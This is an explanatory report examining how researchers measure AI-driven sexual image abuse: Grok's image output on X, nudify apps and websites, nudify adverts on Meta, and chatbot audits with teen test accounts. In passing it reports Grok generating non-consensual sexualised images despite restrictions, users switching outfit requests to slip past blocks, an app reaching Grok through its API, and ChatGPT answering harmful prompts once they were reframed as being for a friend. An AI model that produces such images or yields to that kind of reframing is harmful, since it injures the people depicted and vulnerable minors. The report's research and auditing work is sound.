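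| Sampling frame | 4.6 million images that @Grok posted publicly | Image conversations that ten accounts captured and whose media survived |
| Labelling | AI-assisted, with an F1 score of 95% | AI model, then a person reviewed everything it flagged |

Labelling errors in the later study can't explain the gap. Even if we take the upper end of the range for missed cases and assume that every conversation with lost media was abusive, the rate is only about 11%.

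AI Forensics found that the share of images showing minimal attire fell from 53% before the restrictions to below 10% after them. As a rough estimate, if CCDH's share had fallen in the same proportion, it would have dropped from 65% to about 12% or less. That would account for most of the difference between 65% and 3%, but the mix of users had also changed, and nobody knows whether the share rose or fell again before the Delft team started collecting data in February.

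Grok kept producing sexualised images of people. AI Forensics could still get them on 20 January, and an OECD incident page, *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), summarises Reuters investigations that had the same result in early February. Conger and colleagues had noticed that @Grok by then largely ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

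The Delft data fit that observation. Only 5% of the confirmed cases involved a change into swimwear, although "put her in a bikini" had been the typical request in early January. Far more (54%) involved a sexualised outfit, such as the bunny suit in the paper's title, and 42% involved removing or opening clothes. Perhaps X had blocked particular garments and users moved on to others, but this is a guess without the same breakdown for January.

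Nobody has measured the effect of the different definitions. The Delft definition isn't much stricter than CCDH's about how sexual an image has to be, since a request to undo the top two buttons of a shirt could qualify, but it is stricter about everything else. Unlike the Delft team, CCDH counts a photorealistic picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit, or a holiday photo that already showed a bikini before Grok changed the background. The Delft team could measure the effect by labelling its 50,041 conversations a second time using CCDH's criteria.

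Counting conversations instead of images probably lowers the later figure. Suppose that 97 of 100 conversations are harmless and contain one image each, while the other three are abusive and contain five images each because the user keeps asking for alterations. Then 3% of conversations are abusive, but 13% of images are (15 of 112). The real effect depends on how many images Grok made in each kind of conversation, which the paper doesn't report.

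The effect of the different sampling frames is also unknown. CCDH drew its images from a nearly complete collection made during a craze. The Delft accounts collected an unknown fraction of Grok's output over five quieter weeks. Neither frame includes Grok's private app or website.

For these reasons the 3% can't show how well the restrictions worked. The researchers acknowledge that they have no comparable data from before January, so they can't tell whether abuse had increased or decreased. They did find that it continued throughout the five weeks, at a few percent of image conversations on most days and slightly above 6% on the worst day.

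### Counting requests instead of images

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies online extremism and abuse, counted user requests. For *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), ISD used Brandwatch, a commercial social media search tool, to look for posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. It found more than 428,000 between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. Most dated from the end of December to 11 January, but over 33,000 were from February and over 15,000 from March.

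These numbers count attempts, whether or not @Grok produced an image. The paywall stopped most people from getting one, but anyone could still post a request. A request can also do some harm by itself. ISD describes users replying to women's own photos with threads of increasingly vulgar demands, which the women could read even if no image followed.

A keyword search can overcount requests by including posts that quote a typical request to condemn it, as many people were doing in January, and undercount them by missing unusual wording. Missed requests can also distort the trend. If the keywords reflected phrases that were popular in January, part of the later decline may only mean that users had started asking for bunny suits instead of bikinis. But the count per day fell by nearly 60% from February to March, which is probably too much for a change in wording alone to explain.

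ISD writes that Grok "appears to have stopped producing the requested content". The later Delft study contradicts this. It confirmed 1,526 cases in which Grok produced that content during February and March. ISD's count of requests could not have settled the matter, because it didn't measure how Grok responded.

The Delft study can't supply Grok's compliance rate for such requests on its own, because it only covers conversations in which Grok made an image and leaves out those in which it simply refused. Combining it with ISD's study gives at best a rough estimate. At ISD's average daily rates, users would have posted about 25,000 requests during the 37 days of the Delft collection, and dividing 1,526 by 25,000 gives 6%.

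But that calculation assumes that the ten accounts caught every image conversation. If they caught only a fifth, the same division gives about 30%. The two counts also don't match because ISD counted posts and looked only for requests about women, while the Delft team counted conversations and included men. X could calculate the compliance rate from its own records, but the public data are consistent with both 6% and 30%.

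## Nudify apps in the Apple and Google stores: what download figures show

@Grok posted its pictures in public, so outsiders could collect and count them. A nudify app, which turns a photo of a clothed person into a sexual image, delivers the result privately to the user's phone. Researchers can install the app to test what it does and buy estimates of its downloads, but they can't see what other people made with it.

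The Tech Transparency Project is the research arm of Campaign for Accountability, an American non-profit. Its January 2026 report, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, linked nudify apps to 705 million downloads. A follow-up in April, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, gave a figure of 483 million. Neither total measures misuse, and the lower figure in April doesn't mean that the problem had shrunk.

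### What the investigators tested

In January, TTP searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, along with dozens of apps from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC. The testers uploaded AI-generated photos of fictional women and asked each app to undress them, or to put a clothed woman's face on a naked body. They used only free features. If an app had none, they judged it by its home screen, which might show templates for undressing the woman in an uploaded photo.

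The Tech Transparency Project (TTP) found 55 nudify apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. TTP later described this as more than 100 apps, but 38 were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps. Its definition was broad enough to include apps that would only put a woman in a bikini. AppMagic, a company that sells estimates of how apps perform, put the apps' downloads at 705 million and their revenue at $117 million.

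TTP didn't publish the number of apps it tested in January, so that count can't be expressed as a percentage of the apps tested. For its April investigation, TTP created new Apple and Google accounts, so that earlier activity couldn't influence the results, and searched for "nudify", "undress", "deepfake", "deepnude", "adult AI", "face swap" and "AI NSFW". It tested the top ten apps for each term, including adverts. Many apps came up more than once, which left 46 different apps from Apple and 49 from Google. Of these, 18 Apple apps (39%) and 20 Google apps (41%) could undress women.

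These percentages describe what someone would have found by searching for those seven terms, not what share of all photo apps can undress people or how many people search this way. They also combine very different searches. A separate percentage for each term would be more informative, because the purpose of searching for "nudify" is clear, while someone who types "face swap" may want a joke for a birthday card.

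The testers also recorded the searches that the stores suggested as they typed. When they entered "AI NS", Apple's store suggested "image to video ai nsfw", which led to several nudify apps. Suggested searches led them to nine nudify apps in Apple's store and two in Google's. AppMagic estimated that the nudify apps in this investigation had been downloaded 483 million times and had brought in $122 million in revenue.

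### How an analytics company estimates downloads

Apple doesn't publish download counts. Google gives only ranges, such as 50,000 to 100,000 installs, according to *Beyond Google Play* (2018), a comparison of Android app stores. Each developer can see the exact figures for its own apps, but outsiders usually have to rely on estimates.

AppMagic (2026) derives its estimates from apps' positions in the stores' Top Free and Top Grossing charts in each country. Some publishers also supply their actual download and revenue figures, according to AppMagic's profile on SourceForge, a software directory. AppMagic uses both kinds of data to build a model that converts a chart position into a number of downloads.

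A very simple model of this kind would be

$$\text{daily downloads} = \frac{c}{\text{rank}^{\,b}}$$

where *c* sets the overall level and *b* sets how quickly downloads fall further down the chart. Suppose a publisher reports 50,000 downloads on a day when its app ranked 10th in some country. If *b* is 1, then *c* is 500,000 and the app in 200th place had 2,500 downloads. If *b* is 1.2, the app in 200th place had only about 1,400, which is 45% fewer. The same change lowers the estimate for 20th place by just 13%. AppMagic's real model is surely more complicated, but it has the same basic difficulty with apps that rank far below those whose publishers share data.

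AppMagic's competitors acknowledge this difficulty. Apptopia says its download estimates are 70 to 90% accurate on average and describes lower-ranked apps as "dramatically more volatile and difficult to predict". Appfigures gives no estimate for days when an app's downloads fall below a threshold, which ranges from one to 100 depending on the country and category. If "70% accurate" means an estimate is off by 30%, and every estimate in TTP's January total were off in the same direction, the true total could be anywhere from about 490 million to 920 million. In practice, some of the errors would cancel out.

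Companies that sell app data also have an interest in making their estimates look accurate. *In the Matter of App Annie Inc. and Bertrand Schmitt* (2021), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how App Annie, one of the largest of these companies, told customers that 80 to 90% of its estimates for top-ranked apps were within 20% of the true figure. Between 2014 and 2018, staff secretly altered the model's estimates using confidential figures from developers who had signed up for a free analytics tool. One procedure, called "error-halving", halved any error above a certain percentage. If an app had a million downloads and the model estimated 1.6 million, customers would see 1.3 million. App Annie paid a $10 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

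The SEC's case, which didn't concern AppMagic, shows that a company's estimates can appear very accurate for apps whose real figures it already has but be much less accurate for the rest. A proper test of AppMagic would compare its estimates with the stores' own records for apps whose makers had never shared data with it. No such test seems to exist for nudify apps, though Google's install ranges would allow a rough check of the Android figures.

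The revenue figures probably leave out part of what the apps earn. AppMagic's revenue data for games exclude purchases made through web shops. In PocketGamer.biz's 2024 interview *AppMagic’s CEO on raising $3m, market intelligence price wars*, the chief executive was still planning to add advertising revenue to the company's data. TTP's testers had to watch a 30-second advert before the app Collart would make a free video of a woman undressing. That advert may have earned Collart money that AppMagic didn't count.

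Some downloads may not come from people who want the app. *Uncovering Download Fraud Activities in Mobile App Markets* (2019) used server records from a large Android store to study how developers inflate their download counts, and identified three main types of fraud. If fake downloads push an app up the charts, estimates based on those charts will also be too high.

### Why downloads are not misuse

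Many of the apps in these totals have ordinary uses. AI Dress Up lets people try on clothes in a photo of themselves and has more than 10 million downloads, according to AppMagic. TTP found that the app would also show a woman naked from the waist up after the user tapped to dismiss a warning. Bodiva, which offered ready-made templates for removing people's clothes, had just over 10,000 downloads. A download of either app counts equally toward the total of 705 million.

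TTP gives separate download figures for seven of the 64 apps in its January report, including these two. The seven apps account for about 34 million downloads, or 5% of the total. The other 95% could come mainly from a few very popular apps. *Beyond Google Play* found that the top 0.1% of apps typically account for more than half of a store's downloads.

Getting from downloads to misuse would take at least two more numbers:

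$$\text{abusive images} = \text{downloads} \times \text{share who misuse the app} \times \text{images per misuser}$$

If one in a thousand downloads led to misuse, 705 million downloads would mean 705,000 misusers, and a rate of one in a hundred would mean about 7 million. Outsiders don't know which rate is closer to the truth, or whether a typical misuser makes one image or 50. Download counts also include people who download an app twice, on a phone and a tablet, and people who never open it.

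The totals count downloads over each app's whole lifetime, including any from before it could undress anyone. If a popular cartoon filter added a video generator last month that could make nudes, the total would include all the filter's earlier downloads, even after the developer fixed the problem. When TTP retested DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart for the April report, the apps no longer produced nudity but would still put a woman in a bikini.

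The drop from 705 to 483 million lifetime downloads reflects a different selection of apps, since the total for a fixed set can't fall unless AppMagic revises its estimates. CNBC's list contributed only to the January set, and the stores removed dozens of apps between the January and April reports. Revenue rose slightly even though downloads were 31% lower, which also suggests a different mix of apps.

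In October, Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reported a total more than eleven times as large as April's:

| Report | How the testers found apps | Nudify apps found | Lifetime downloads | Lifetime revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Searches and a list from CNBC | 64 | 705 million | $117 million |
| April 2026 | Seven search terms, top ten results, and the stores' own suggestions | 18 of 46 (Apple) and 20 of 49 (Google), plus 11 through suggestions | 483 million | $122 million |
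| October 2026 | Searches from four accounts for a 13-year-old boy | 135 | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

Nudify apps can't have gained five billion downloads in six months. AppMagic estimates that ChatGPT was the most downloaded app in the world in 2025, with 990 million downloads. The October list must include some very popular general-purpose apps. The three totals don't show a real trend, because the fall in spring and sharp rise in autumn that they suggest did not happen.

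It isn't clear how many apps the April total covers. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes it to 38 apps, the sum of 18 in Apple's store and 20 in Google's, which would count any app found in both stores twice. But according to 9to5Mac's *New report claims App Store search suggestions and ads steered users*, Apple's reply concerned 28 apps in its store alone. The ten beyond TTP's 18 were probably mostly apps the testers had reached through search suggestions.

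Apple removed 15 of those 28 apps and gave the developers of six others 14 days to fix problems. It found no violation in the remaining seven, so Apple and TTP disagree about a quarter of the list. In Google's store, one disputed app is Reface, a face-swap app that TTP couldn't test for free but classed as a nudify app. Its home page offered templates showing women in bikinis and on Playboy covers. Reface's lawyer called these "entertainment and parody" and said Google had investigated the app after the January report and found it fully compliant. Counting one disputed app with 100 million downloads would add all of those downloads to the total.

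Other developers accepted the criticism. Bizo Mobile, the Polish company behind AI Dress Up, told TTP that the app "should not behave in this way" and released a fix for Android, with an iPhone version to follow. Swapify, a face-swap company, called its app's test result a "potential edge case or enforcement gap". Many developers didn't reply.

### Misuse of Grok inside another company's app

Download figures also give little information about whose AI model made the images. In April, TTP searched Apple's store for "undress" and found an app called Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat. When the testers uploaded a photo of a woman in a sweatshirt, they saw a notice that xAI might process their chats and images. They agreed and typed "Show this person topless", and the app produced an image of her naked from the waist up. Its developer, Masaki Matsushita in Tokyo, confirmed that the app used Grok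 to generate images but claimed to have had "no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content".

TTP had also tested xAI's own Grok app on an iPhone and an Android phone, and both versions refused to undress women. Anyone who tested only that app might have concluded that xAI had solved the problem.

Matsushita's app presumably sent requests to Grok through xAI's API, in which case no single company would have had complete information about how the app was used. Apple could see who downloaded the app and paid for it, but not what they asked it to do. Matsushita could see which user had sent a request. xAI would receive the photo and the prompt, but under Matsushita's account, so thousands of people could look like one customer unless Matsushita passed on a way to tell them apart. If xAI had closed that account, its statistics might have shown a single ban, however many people had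 been making nudes. AppMagic would count the downloads under Matsushita's app, not under Grok.

After hearing from TTP, Matsushita tightened the moderation settings for images, renamed the app Chat AI - Simple AI and raised its age rating from 16+ to 18+. The app still runs on Grok. The developer apparently controlled at least some of the safeguards, though the settings could have been part of either xAI's service or the app. Neither xAI nor its parent company, SpaceX, replied to TTP.

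Outsiders know about xAI's role only because the app displayed a notice and the developer answered questions. Most users cannot tell which model an app runs on, so nobody can work out from store data what share of nudify apps rely on each AI company.

Requests can also pass through a third company. Collart told TTP that it had been integrating OpenAI's moderation tool to check users' requests. OpenAI may therefore receive requests to undress people that never reach its own image models, including requests that Collart then blocks.

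### Why other searches found few apps or none

At about the time of TTP's first report, however, early tests by AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated systems, suggested that "really obvious" nudify tools were hard to find in the Apple and Google stores. Oliver Marsh, the group's head of tech research, describes the work in *Sexualized images on X*. The group requested data from several platforms under EU law. X refused, but Apple and Google made access fairly easy for their stores.

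This fits with what TTP found, because most nudify apps in the stores aren't obvious. None of the apps TTP names in its January and April reports has "nudify" or "undress" in its title, and they have names like Best Body AI — Fashion Editor and FaceTool. Searching store listings for incriminating words would probably miss many of them. TTP instead installed apps and tried them.

In March 2026, ISD searched both stores using common terms for nudify apps and found many. In June, it found none using the same terms. ISD concluded that the stores had acted against apps openly marketed for undressing people, but warned that general photo editors and face-swap apps are harder to detect with keywords.

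After the January report, Apple removed 28 apps by its own count (27 by TTP's) and Google removed 31. ForkLog's *Apple and Google Remove AI ‘Undressing’ Apps from Stores* notes that two apps returned after their developers fixed the problems. After the April report, Apple removed 15 and Google seven. A Google spokesperson told TTP that the company investigates violations when people report them and that its enforcement was continuing.

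But Apple had also blocked search terms. In April it told 9to5Mac that it had already blocked many of the terms in TTP's report and had since blocked more. A search for a blocked term such as "nudify" returns nothing, even if every app that used to appear is still available under "photo editor". ISD's June searches therefore can't distinguish blocked terms from removed apps. They show that the apps had become harder to find by name, which may well have put off some casual users, but they don't show how many apps were left.

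Some apps evidently remained in the stores. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Apple then removed several (Pal, 2026, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*). *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that TTP used broader searches, such as "AI video generator", for its October investigation. Even with parental controls on, the testers could download 24 nudify apps from Apple's store and 51 from Google's. TTP also found that apps kept working on its test phones after the stores had removed them, so removing apps prevents new downloads but doesn't necessarily stop existing users from using them.

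Testing every app that a search returns can still miss some nudify apps. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026) summarises a WIRED investigation, based on work by Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, into more than 400 connected apps and websites that posed as everyday tools. One, Viefur, offered to turn pet photos into portraits. After installation, each app contacted a server that determined whether the user saw the innocent version or one that made pornographic deepfakes. Arriving through a Facebook or Instagram advert seems to have been one trigger for the explicit version. Apple removed 19 of the apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

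A tester who found Viefur by searching the store might therefore have seen only pet portraits and recorded the app as harmless, while someone who tapped the advert could have found a deepfake generator in the same app. Both would count equally as downloads.

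## Nudify websites and their adverts: traffic estimates and ad archives

Many nudify tools run as websites. The user uploads a photo and gets the result in the browser, so there is no download for an app store to record or for AppMagic to estimate. Researchers instead estimate how many people visit these sites, mostly with figures from Similarweb, which sells web traffic estimates.

Three groups have published traffic totals for nudify websites. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, reported in *A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023) that 34 providers had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Lakatos and Mantzarlis, writing for Indicator in July 2025, reviewed 85 sites by hand and estimated their combined traffic at 18.5 million visitors a month. In March 2026, ISD compiled a list of 181 sites that together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month.

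### Three lists of websites

| Count | Sites | When | Monthly visitors | Visitors per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika (Lakatos) | 34 | September 2023 | 24 million | 706,000 |
| Indicator (Lakatos and Mantzarlis) | 85 | Published July 2025 | 18.5 million | 218,000 |
| ISD | 181, of which 160 had traffic data | December 2025 to March 2026 | 40.1 million | 251,000 |

These totals probably differ because the three groups counted different sites. If the totals showed a real trend, the audience would have shrunk by almost a quarter in under two years, while the number of sites more than doubled. The audience would then have more than doubled in less than a year.

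Lakatos doesn't explain how Graphika chose its 34 providers. ISD began with search terms on Google, Bing and Yahoo and followed links from the results to further sites, a method called snowball sampling. It also collected links from social media posts, then checked each site by hand. A longer search of this kind mostly finds smaller sites, which increase the site count much more than the total traffic.

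The definition of a nudify site matters more. ISD included face-swap sites, video generators, photo editors and clothes changers if people could use them to sexualise a photo of a real person. A popular photo editor with weak safeguards could therefore add millions of visitors to the total who only wanted to remove a background. ISD's busiest site had more than nine million visitors a month, over a fifth of ISD's total and equal to about half the traffic of all 85 sites on Indicator's list. Including or excluding a single site of that size could change the apparent trend.

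Indicator (2025) found that ten of the top sites it tracks had just over 10 million visits in October 2025. ISD's ten largest sites had 161 million visits from December to February, or about 54 million a month. It's hard to believe that traffic grew fivefold in about three months, so ISD's top ten almost certainly includes some very large sites that Indicator's ten did not.

Following the same sites over time gives a fairer comparison. Visits to Indicator's ten sites rose by 4% in six months. This is the best evidence on growth among these counts, but it leaves out new sites. An operator who moves to a new web address can also seem to lose all their traffic. Clothoff, one of the best-known nudify sites, had 1.98 million visits to its main address in October, more than twice its monthly average for December to May. If Clothoff was one of the ten, total visits to the other nine must have fallen.

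A fixed list can also exaggerate growth. Lakatos counted posts and comments on Reddit and X that linked to the 34 websites or to 52 Telegram channels offering the same service. The count rose 25-fold, from 1,280 in 2022 to more than 32,100 in the first nine months of 2023. But Graphika compiled its list in 2023, so the list would include services that became popular that year and miss any that were popular in 2022 and then closed. A list compiled in 2022 would probably have shown less growth.

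ISD writes that the market "appears to have grown even further" since Graphika's count. That may well be true, but comparing the two totals can't establish it. Establishing growth would require repeating the same search with the same rules every year and reporting traffic to old and new sites separately.

### Why 24 million visitors are not 24 million people

Graphika and ISD added up the unique visitors of each site, so a person who visited three sites in a month counts three times in the total. Similarweb counts devices, so someone who visited the same site on both a phone and a laptop counts twice.

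The press soon dropped this distinction. Murphy (2023) wrote in *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring*, a Bloomberg story carried by Fortune, that "24 million people visited undressing websites" in September. If each person had used one device and visited three of the sites on average, the number of people would have been 8 million.

The figures for the largest sites count visits rather than unique visitors, so they can't be compared with these totals. Someone who returns every day makes about 30 visits a month but counts as one unique visitor.

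### How Similarweb estimates traffic

*Measuring user interactions with websites* (Jansen, Jung and Salminen, 2022) describes three main sources of Similarweb's data. The first is a panel, reportedly of 400 million people, whose software records which sites they visit. Some website owners also give Similarweb access to their own traffic records, and internet service providers and others supply further data. Similarweb combines these sources in a statistical model, the details of which are secret. When a site appears in more than one source, the company can check the sources against each other and adjust the model.

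The simplest way to use a panel is to scale it up:

$$\text{estimated visitors} = \text{panel members who visited} \times \frac{\text{all internet users}}{\text{panel members}}$$

Traffic estimates based on a panel of internet users are very unreliable for small sites, because few panel members visit them. If a panel contains one in every hundred internet users and 100 panel members visit a site in a month, the estimate is 10,000 visitors. The 95% range for chance error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of panel members who visited, or about 20% either way in this case. If only four members visit, the estimate is 400 and the error is almost 100%. Similarweb gave no figure for 21 of ISD's 181 sites, which ISD attributes to low traffic or insufficient data.

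A bigger panel reduces chance error but not bias. If panel members hide half their visits to nudify sites from the software, the estimate will be half the true number, however large the panel is.

### How large the errors are

Jansen and colleagues tested Similarweb by comparing its traffic estimates for 86 websites with Google Analytics figures from September 2019 to August 2020. Google Analytics relies on code that a site's owner adds to its pages to report each visit.

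They report that Similarweb's figures were on average 19.4% lower than Google Analytics' for visits and 38.7% lower for unique visitors. The gaps are larger when calculated from the paper's totals. Similarweb estimated 1,060 million visits a month against 1,704 million in Google Analytics, 38% lower, and 439 million unique visitors against 835 million, 47% lower. The smaller percentages might be averages across sites, which would give a small site as much weight as a large one, but the paper describes them as shares of the totals.

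Similarweb did much better at ranking sites. The correlation between the two services was 0.954 for visits and 0.967 for unique visitors, where 1 would be perfect agreement. ISD's finding about which nudify site is busiest is therefore probably more reliable than the figure of nine million visitors for that site.

These results may overstate how accurate Similarweb is for nudify sites. The researchers began with 91 websites but dropped five because the two services' figures differed by orders of magnitude, and they could not find out why. If the same share of ISD's 160 sites had errors that large, about nine would be affected, and a tenfold error for one of the biggest could distort the total.

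All 86 websites had also given Similarweb access to their Google Analytics accounts, so the company could have used the correct figures to tune its model. As with App Annie's app estimates, accuracy for businesses that share their data is weak evidence of accuracy for the rest, and operators of nudify sites have few reasons to share theirs. Similarweb can also overestimate traffic. Jansen and colleagues cite a comparison of 487 Czech websites in which its estimates tended to be too high, and only 49% of them were within 30% of the other measure.

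Google Analytics isn't a reliable benchmark for unique visitors either. It recognises returning visitors by cookies, small files stored in the browser, so it counts someone who deletes their cookies or browses in a private window as a new visitor each time. The researchers guess that this inflates Google's count by 20 to 30%, and that Similarweb may be closer to the truth for large sites.

People who visit nudify sites probably want to hide it, and private browsing is an obvious way to do so. This would make Google Analytics overcount visitors even more than usual. Similarweb would be more likely to miss visits, because a panel member can switch to a browser or device without the tracking software. A model tuned on ordinary websites would not correct for this (42% of the sites in the test were news and media). So Similarweb's figures are probably less accurate for nudify sites than for newspapers,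 and more likely to be too low than too high, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Figures for single countries are also uncertain because visitors can disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN). ISD gives this warning about its estimate that 3.1 million of the 161 million visits to the ten largest sites came from the UK. Eighteen of the 181 sites did not appear to be accessible from the UK, so people there would have needed a VPN to use them and might have been counted as visitors from another country.

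### From visits to revenue

Lakatos and Mantzarlis also produced what they believe is the first estimate of the industry's turnover. They put the revenue of 18 sites at between $2.6 million and $18.4 million over six months. The calculation starts with the number of visits that the sites sent to payment providers:

$$\text{revenue} = \text{visits to payment providers} \times \text{share who pay} \times \text{price}$$

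The upper figure is seven times the lower one. Most of that difference must come from the share of people assumed to pay, unless the two ends of the estimate used prices much further apart than the typical ones. ISD found that monthly subscriptions typically cost between $9.99 and $19.99, so prices in that range could explain only a factor of two. Errors in the traffic data can't explain the difference, because both figures use the same visits.

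In an invented example, 18 sites send two million visits to payment providers and the price is $20. Revenue would be $2.6 million if 6.5% of the visits ended in a payment and $18.4 million if 46% did. Outsiders can't tell which is closer, because someone who reaches the payment page and leaves without paying looks the same in the traffic data as someone who pays. Better traffic data wouldn't help much. If Similarweb had missed 38% of the visits, correcting for it would raise the range to between $4.2 million and $30 million, and the top would still be seven times the bottom. Sales records from even a few of the sites would narrow the range far more.

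The method also misses some income. A subscription that renews automatically doesn't send the customer back to the payment provider, and Indicator (2026) notes that the most popular services appear to have a steady stream of repeat customers. Some customers pay in ways that are harder to trace. ISD found that at least four of the 28 sites it examined closely accept Telegram Stars, a currency that people buy inside the messaging app Telegram. Another site recruited people to collect payments through their personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Cash App.

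Revenue gives only a rough estimate of the number of images. ISD found that people who buy credits typically pay $0.10 to $0.50 per image, so the estimated revenue would pay for anything from 5 million to 184 million images. That range leaves out the free images that most sites offer to attract new users, and it includes credits that people bought but never used.

### Adverts in Meta's archive

Researchers can rely less on estimates for adverts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs a public archive called the Ad Library, where anyone can search for adverts and see who placed them and whether Meta removed them. Indicator used it to find more than 25,000 adverts for nudify tools in 2025. A later audit, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (Mantzarlis, 2026), counted 11,336 between February and early September 2026.

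That works out at about 2,100 a month in 2025 and 1,600 a month in the later audit. But each count includes only the adverts that Indicator found, so advertising may not have fallen. According to The News International's *Meta ran 7,600 China-linked AI nudify ads, report says* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project found about 7,600 nudify adverts placed through a single Beijing agency, GatherOne. Mantzarlis could link only about 40 of his 11,336 adverts to that agency, based on similar names. If the names are a good guide, the two collections barely overlap and together contain almost 19,000 adverts. If one group had found them all, advertising might appear to have grown in 2026.

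Ecologists use the overlap between two catches to estimate the size of an animal population. They multiply the two catches and divide by the number of animals caught both times. If all 40 adverts were in both collections, this would give

$$\frac{11{,}336 \times 7{,}600}{40} \approx 2.2 \text{ million adverts}$$

This number isn't credible, because the formula assumes that each search was equally likely to find any advert, and the Tech Transparency Project's adverts all came from one agency. Still, such a small overlap suggests there are many more adverts that neither group found.

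The archive also counts an advert again each time someone posts it. ISD found that advertisers had posted one advert more than 600 times between April and July 2025, through pages with stock or AI-generated profile pictures. The number of adverts in the archive may therefore be much higher than the number of campaigns.

By September 2026 Meta had removed 85.7% of the adverts in Mantzarlis' audit, leaving 1,616. This percentage doesn't measure the share of nudify adverts that Meta catches, because the archive leaves out any that Meta rejected before they ran. If Meta had rejected another 100,000, it would have caught 98.5% of the total. The percentage also counts adverts that Meta removed late, and an advert removed after three weeks has already reached most of its audience.

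At least 5,909 of the adverts in the audit, or 52%, promoted web addresses or came from publishers that Indicator had already documented and reported to Meta. The share among all nudify adverts may be lower, since known names are easier to search for. Still, thousands of adverts got through even though Meta had the information to recognise them. Meta told Indicator that criminals were adapting their tactics to get around its moderation.

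An advert doesn't prove that the advertised tool works. Indicator found some adverts for services that never delivered the promised nudes, apparently because scammers had joined the trend. Most of the others promoted small websites and apps, with tens of thousands of monthly visits or a similar number of downloads. The biggest services relied more on links from pornographic websites and adult content creators.

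In ISD's traffic data, just over half of the visits to the ten largest sites were direct, with no link from another site recorded, and a quarter came from search engines. Facebook and Instagram together sent about 855,000 of the 161 million visits, or 0.5%. YouTube sent more than twice as many, and ISD found numerous videos there promoting nudify apps. If Meta blocked every advert, the largest sites might lose very little traffic, although some of the small ones could lose much of theirs.

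Advert archives also don't include promotion that nobody pays a platform to show. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes a network of about 45,000 X accounts, very likely automated, that had promoted one nudify service since April 2025. The accounts used ordinary posts, so researchers have to find this promotion with other methods.

### How many people saw the adverts

The number of adverts is a poor measure of how many people saw them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish how many people in the EU each advert reached, and Meta provides the same information for the UK but not for the rest of the world.

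In summer 2025 Indicator and the American Sunlight Project, a group that campaigns against disinformation, examined 4,215 nudify adverts that Meta had run since 11 June. The adverts had reached 359,547 users in the EU and the UK, an average of about 85 per advert. If that total is the sum of the adverts' separate audiences, it counts each person once for every advert they saw.

Indicator then used relative population to estimate that the worldwide reach was "comfortably in the seven figures". The EU and the UK have about 520 million people and the world has about 8.2 billion, so the calculation is roughly

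$$359{,}547 \times \frac{8{,}200}{520} \approx 5.7 \text{ million}$$

This assumes that the adverts were as common everywhere else as they were in Europe. They can't have been as common in China, which blocks Facebook and Instagram, and leaving China out lowers the result to about 4.7 million. The advertisers' choice of audience could change the result much more. The formula gives too low a figure if they mainly targeted Americans, and too high a figure if they paid only for European audiences, because the adverts would then have reached nobody elsewhere. But Indicator's cautious wording would still be correct if the estimate were far too high, since the adverts had to reach only about 640,000 people outside the EU and the UK for the total to pass one million.

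The same EU law requires platforms to show who paid for an advert, which should help researchers work out how many businesses are behind thousands of adverts. But Meta accepted names such as "ddd" and "111". Indicator found that the information on adverts shown in Singapore and Taiwan was more accurate.

### Images, victims and models

Like download counts, figures for traffic, revenue and adverts don't show what people did with the tools. ISD's researchers did not generate any images, partly because their uploads could help train the tools and their payments would go to the operators. They relied mainly on the sites' own descriptions and other people's research to judge the quality of the results.

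Surveys are a better way to estimate how many people appear in deepfake nudes. Lakatos and Mantzarlis cite one by Save the Children in Spain, in which one in five young people said someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude while they were minors. But people can only report images they know about, and victims may not know which tool was used.

Finding out which AI model a site runs on is just as difficult. Lakatos and Mantzarlis could tell from the code of the 85 websites that 62 appeared to use Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or delivering content, and that 53 let users sign in with a Google account. But the model runs on a server, and the code sent to a visitor's browser doesn't have to name it. ISD says these tools are typically built on open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, but nobody has counted how many of the sites use each one. Google could at least count how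 many of its accounts had signed in to those 53 sites, counting each account only once even if it had signed in to several.

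## Testing chatbots with research accounts

Outside researchers can't read other people's conversations with a chatbot, so they create accounts and test it themselves. They may pose as a 13-year-old, for example, then ask for things the chatbot ought to refuse and record the answers. TTP tested nudify apps in much the same way, whereas the Delft team used its accounts on X only to read what other people had posted.

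The main result of such a test, or audit, is usually a compliance rate, the share of the auditor's requests that the chatbot fulfils. The auditor chooses the accounts' ages and settings, writes a list of prompts, sends them, and grades the answers against a written definition. Using the same list each time lets the auditor compare results across models or dates. Auditors often send each prompt several times, because a chatbot can refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time.

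### 1,200 answers to 60 prompts

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT with three free accounts, each registered to a fictional 13-year-old in the United States. One was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight and one was curious about alcohol and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each and worked through them in conversations of up to two hours. When ChatGPT refused, they tried saying the request was for a friend or a presentation, and it often answered.

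They then sent each of the 60 prompts to the model 20 times through OpenAI's API. One researcher labelled an answer harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour, a second checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. They classed 638 of the 1,200 answers, or 53%, as harmful.

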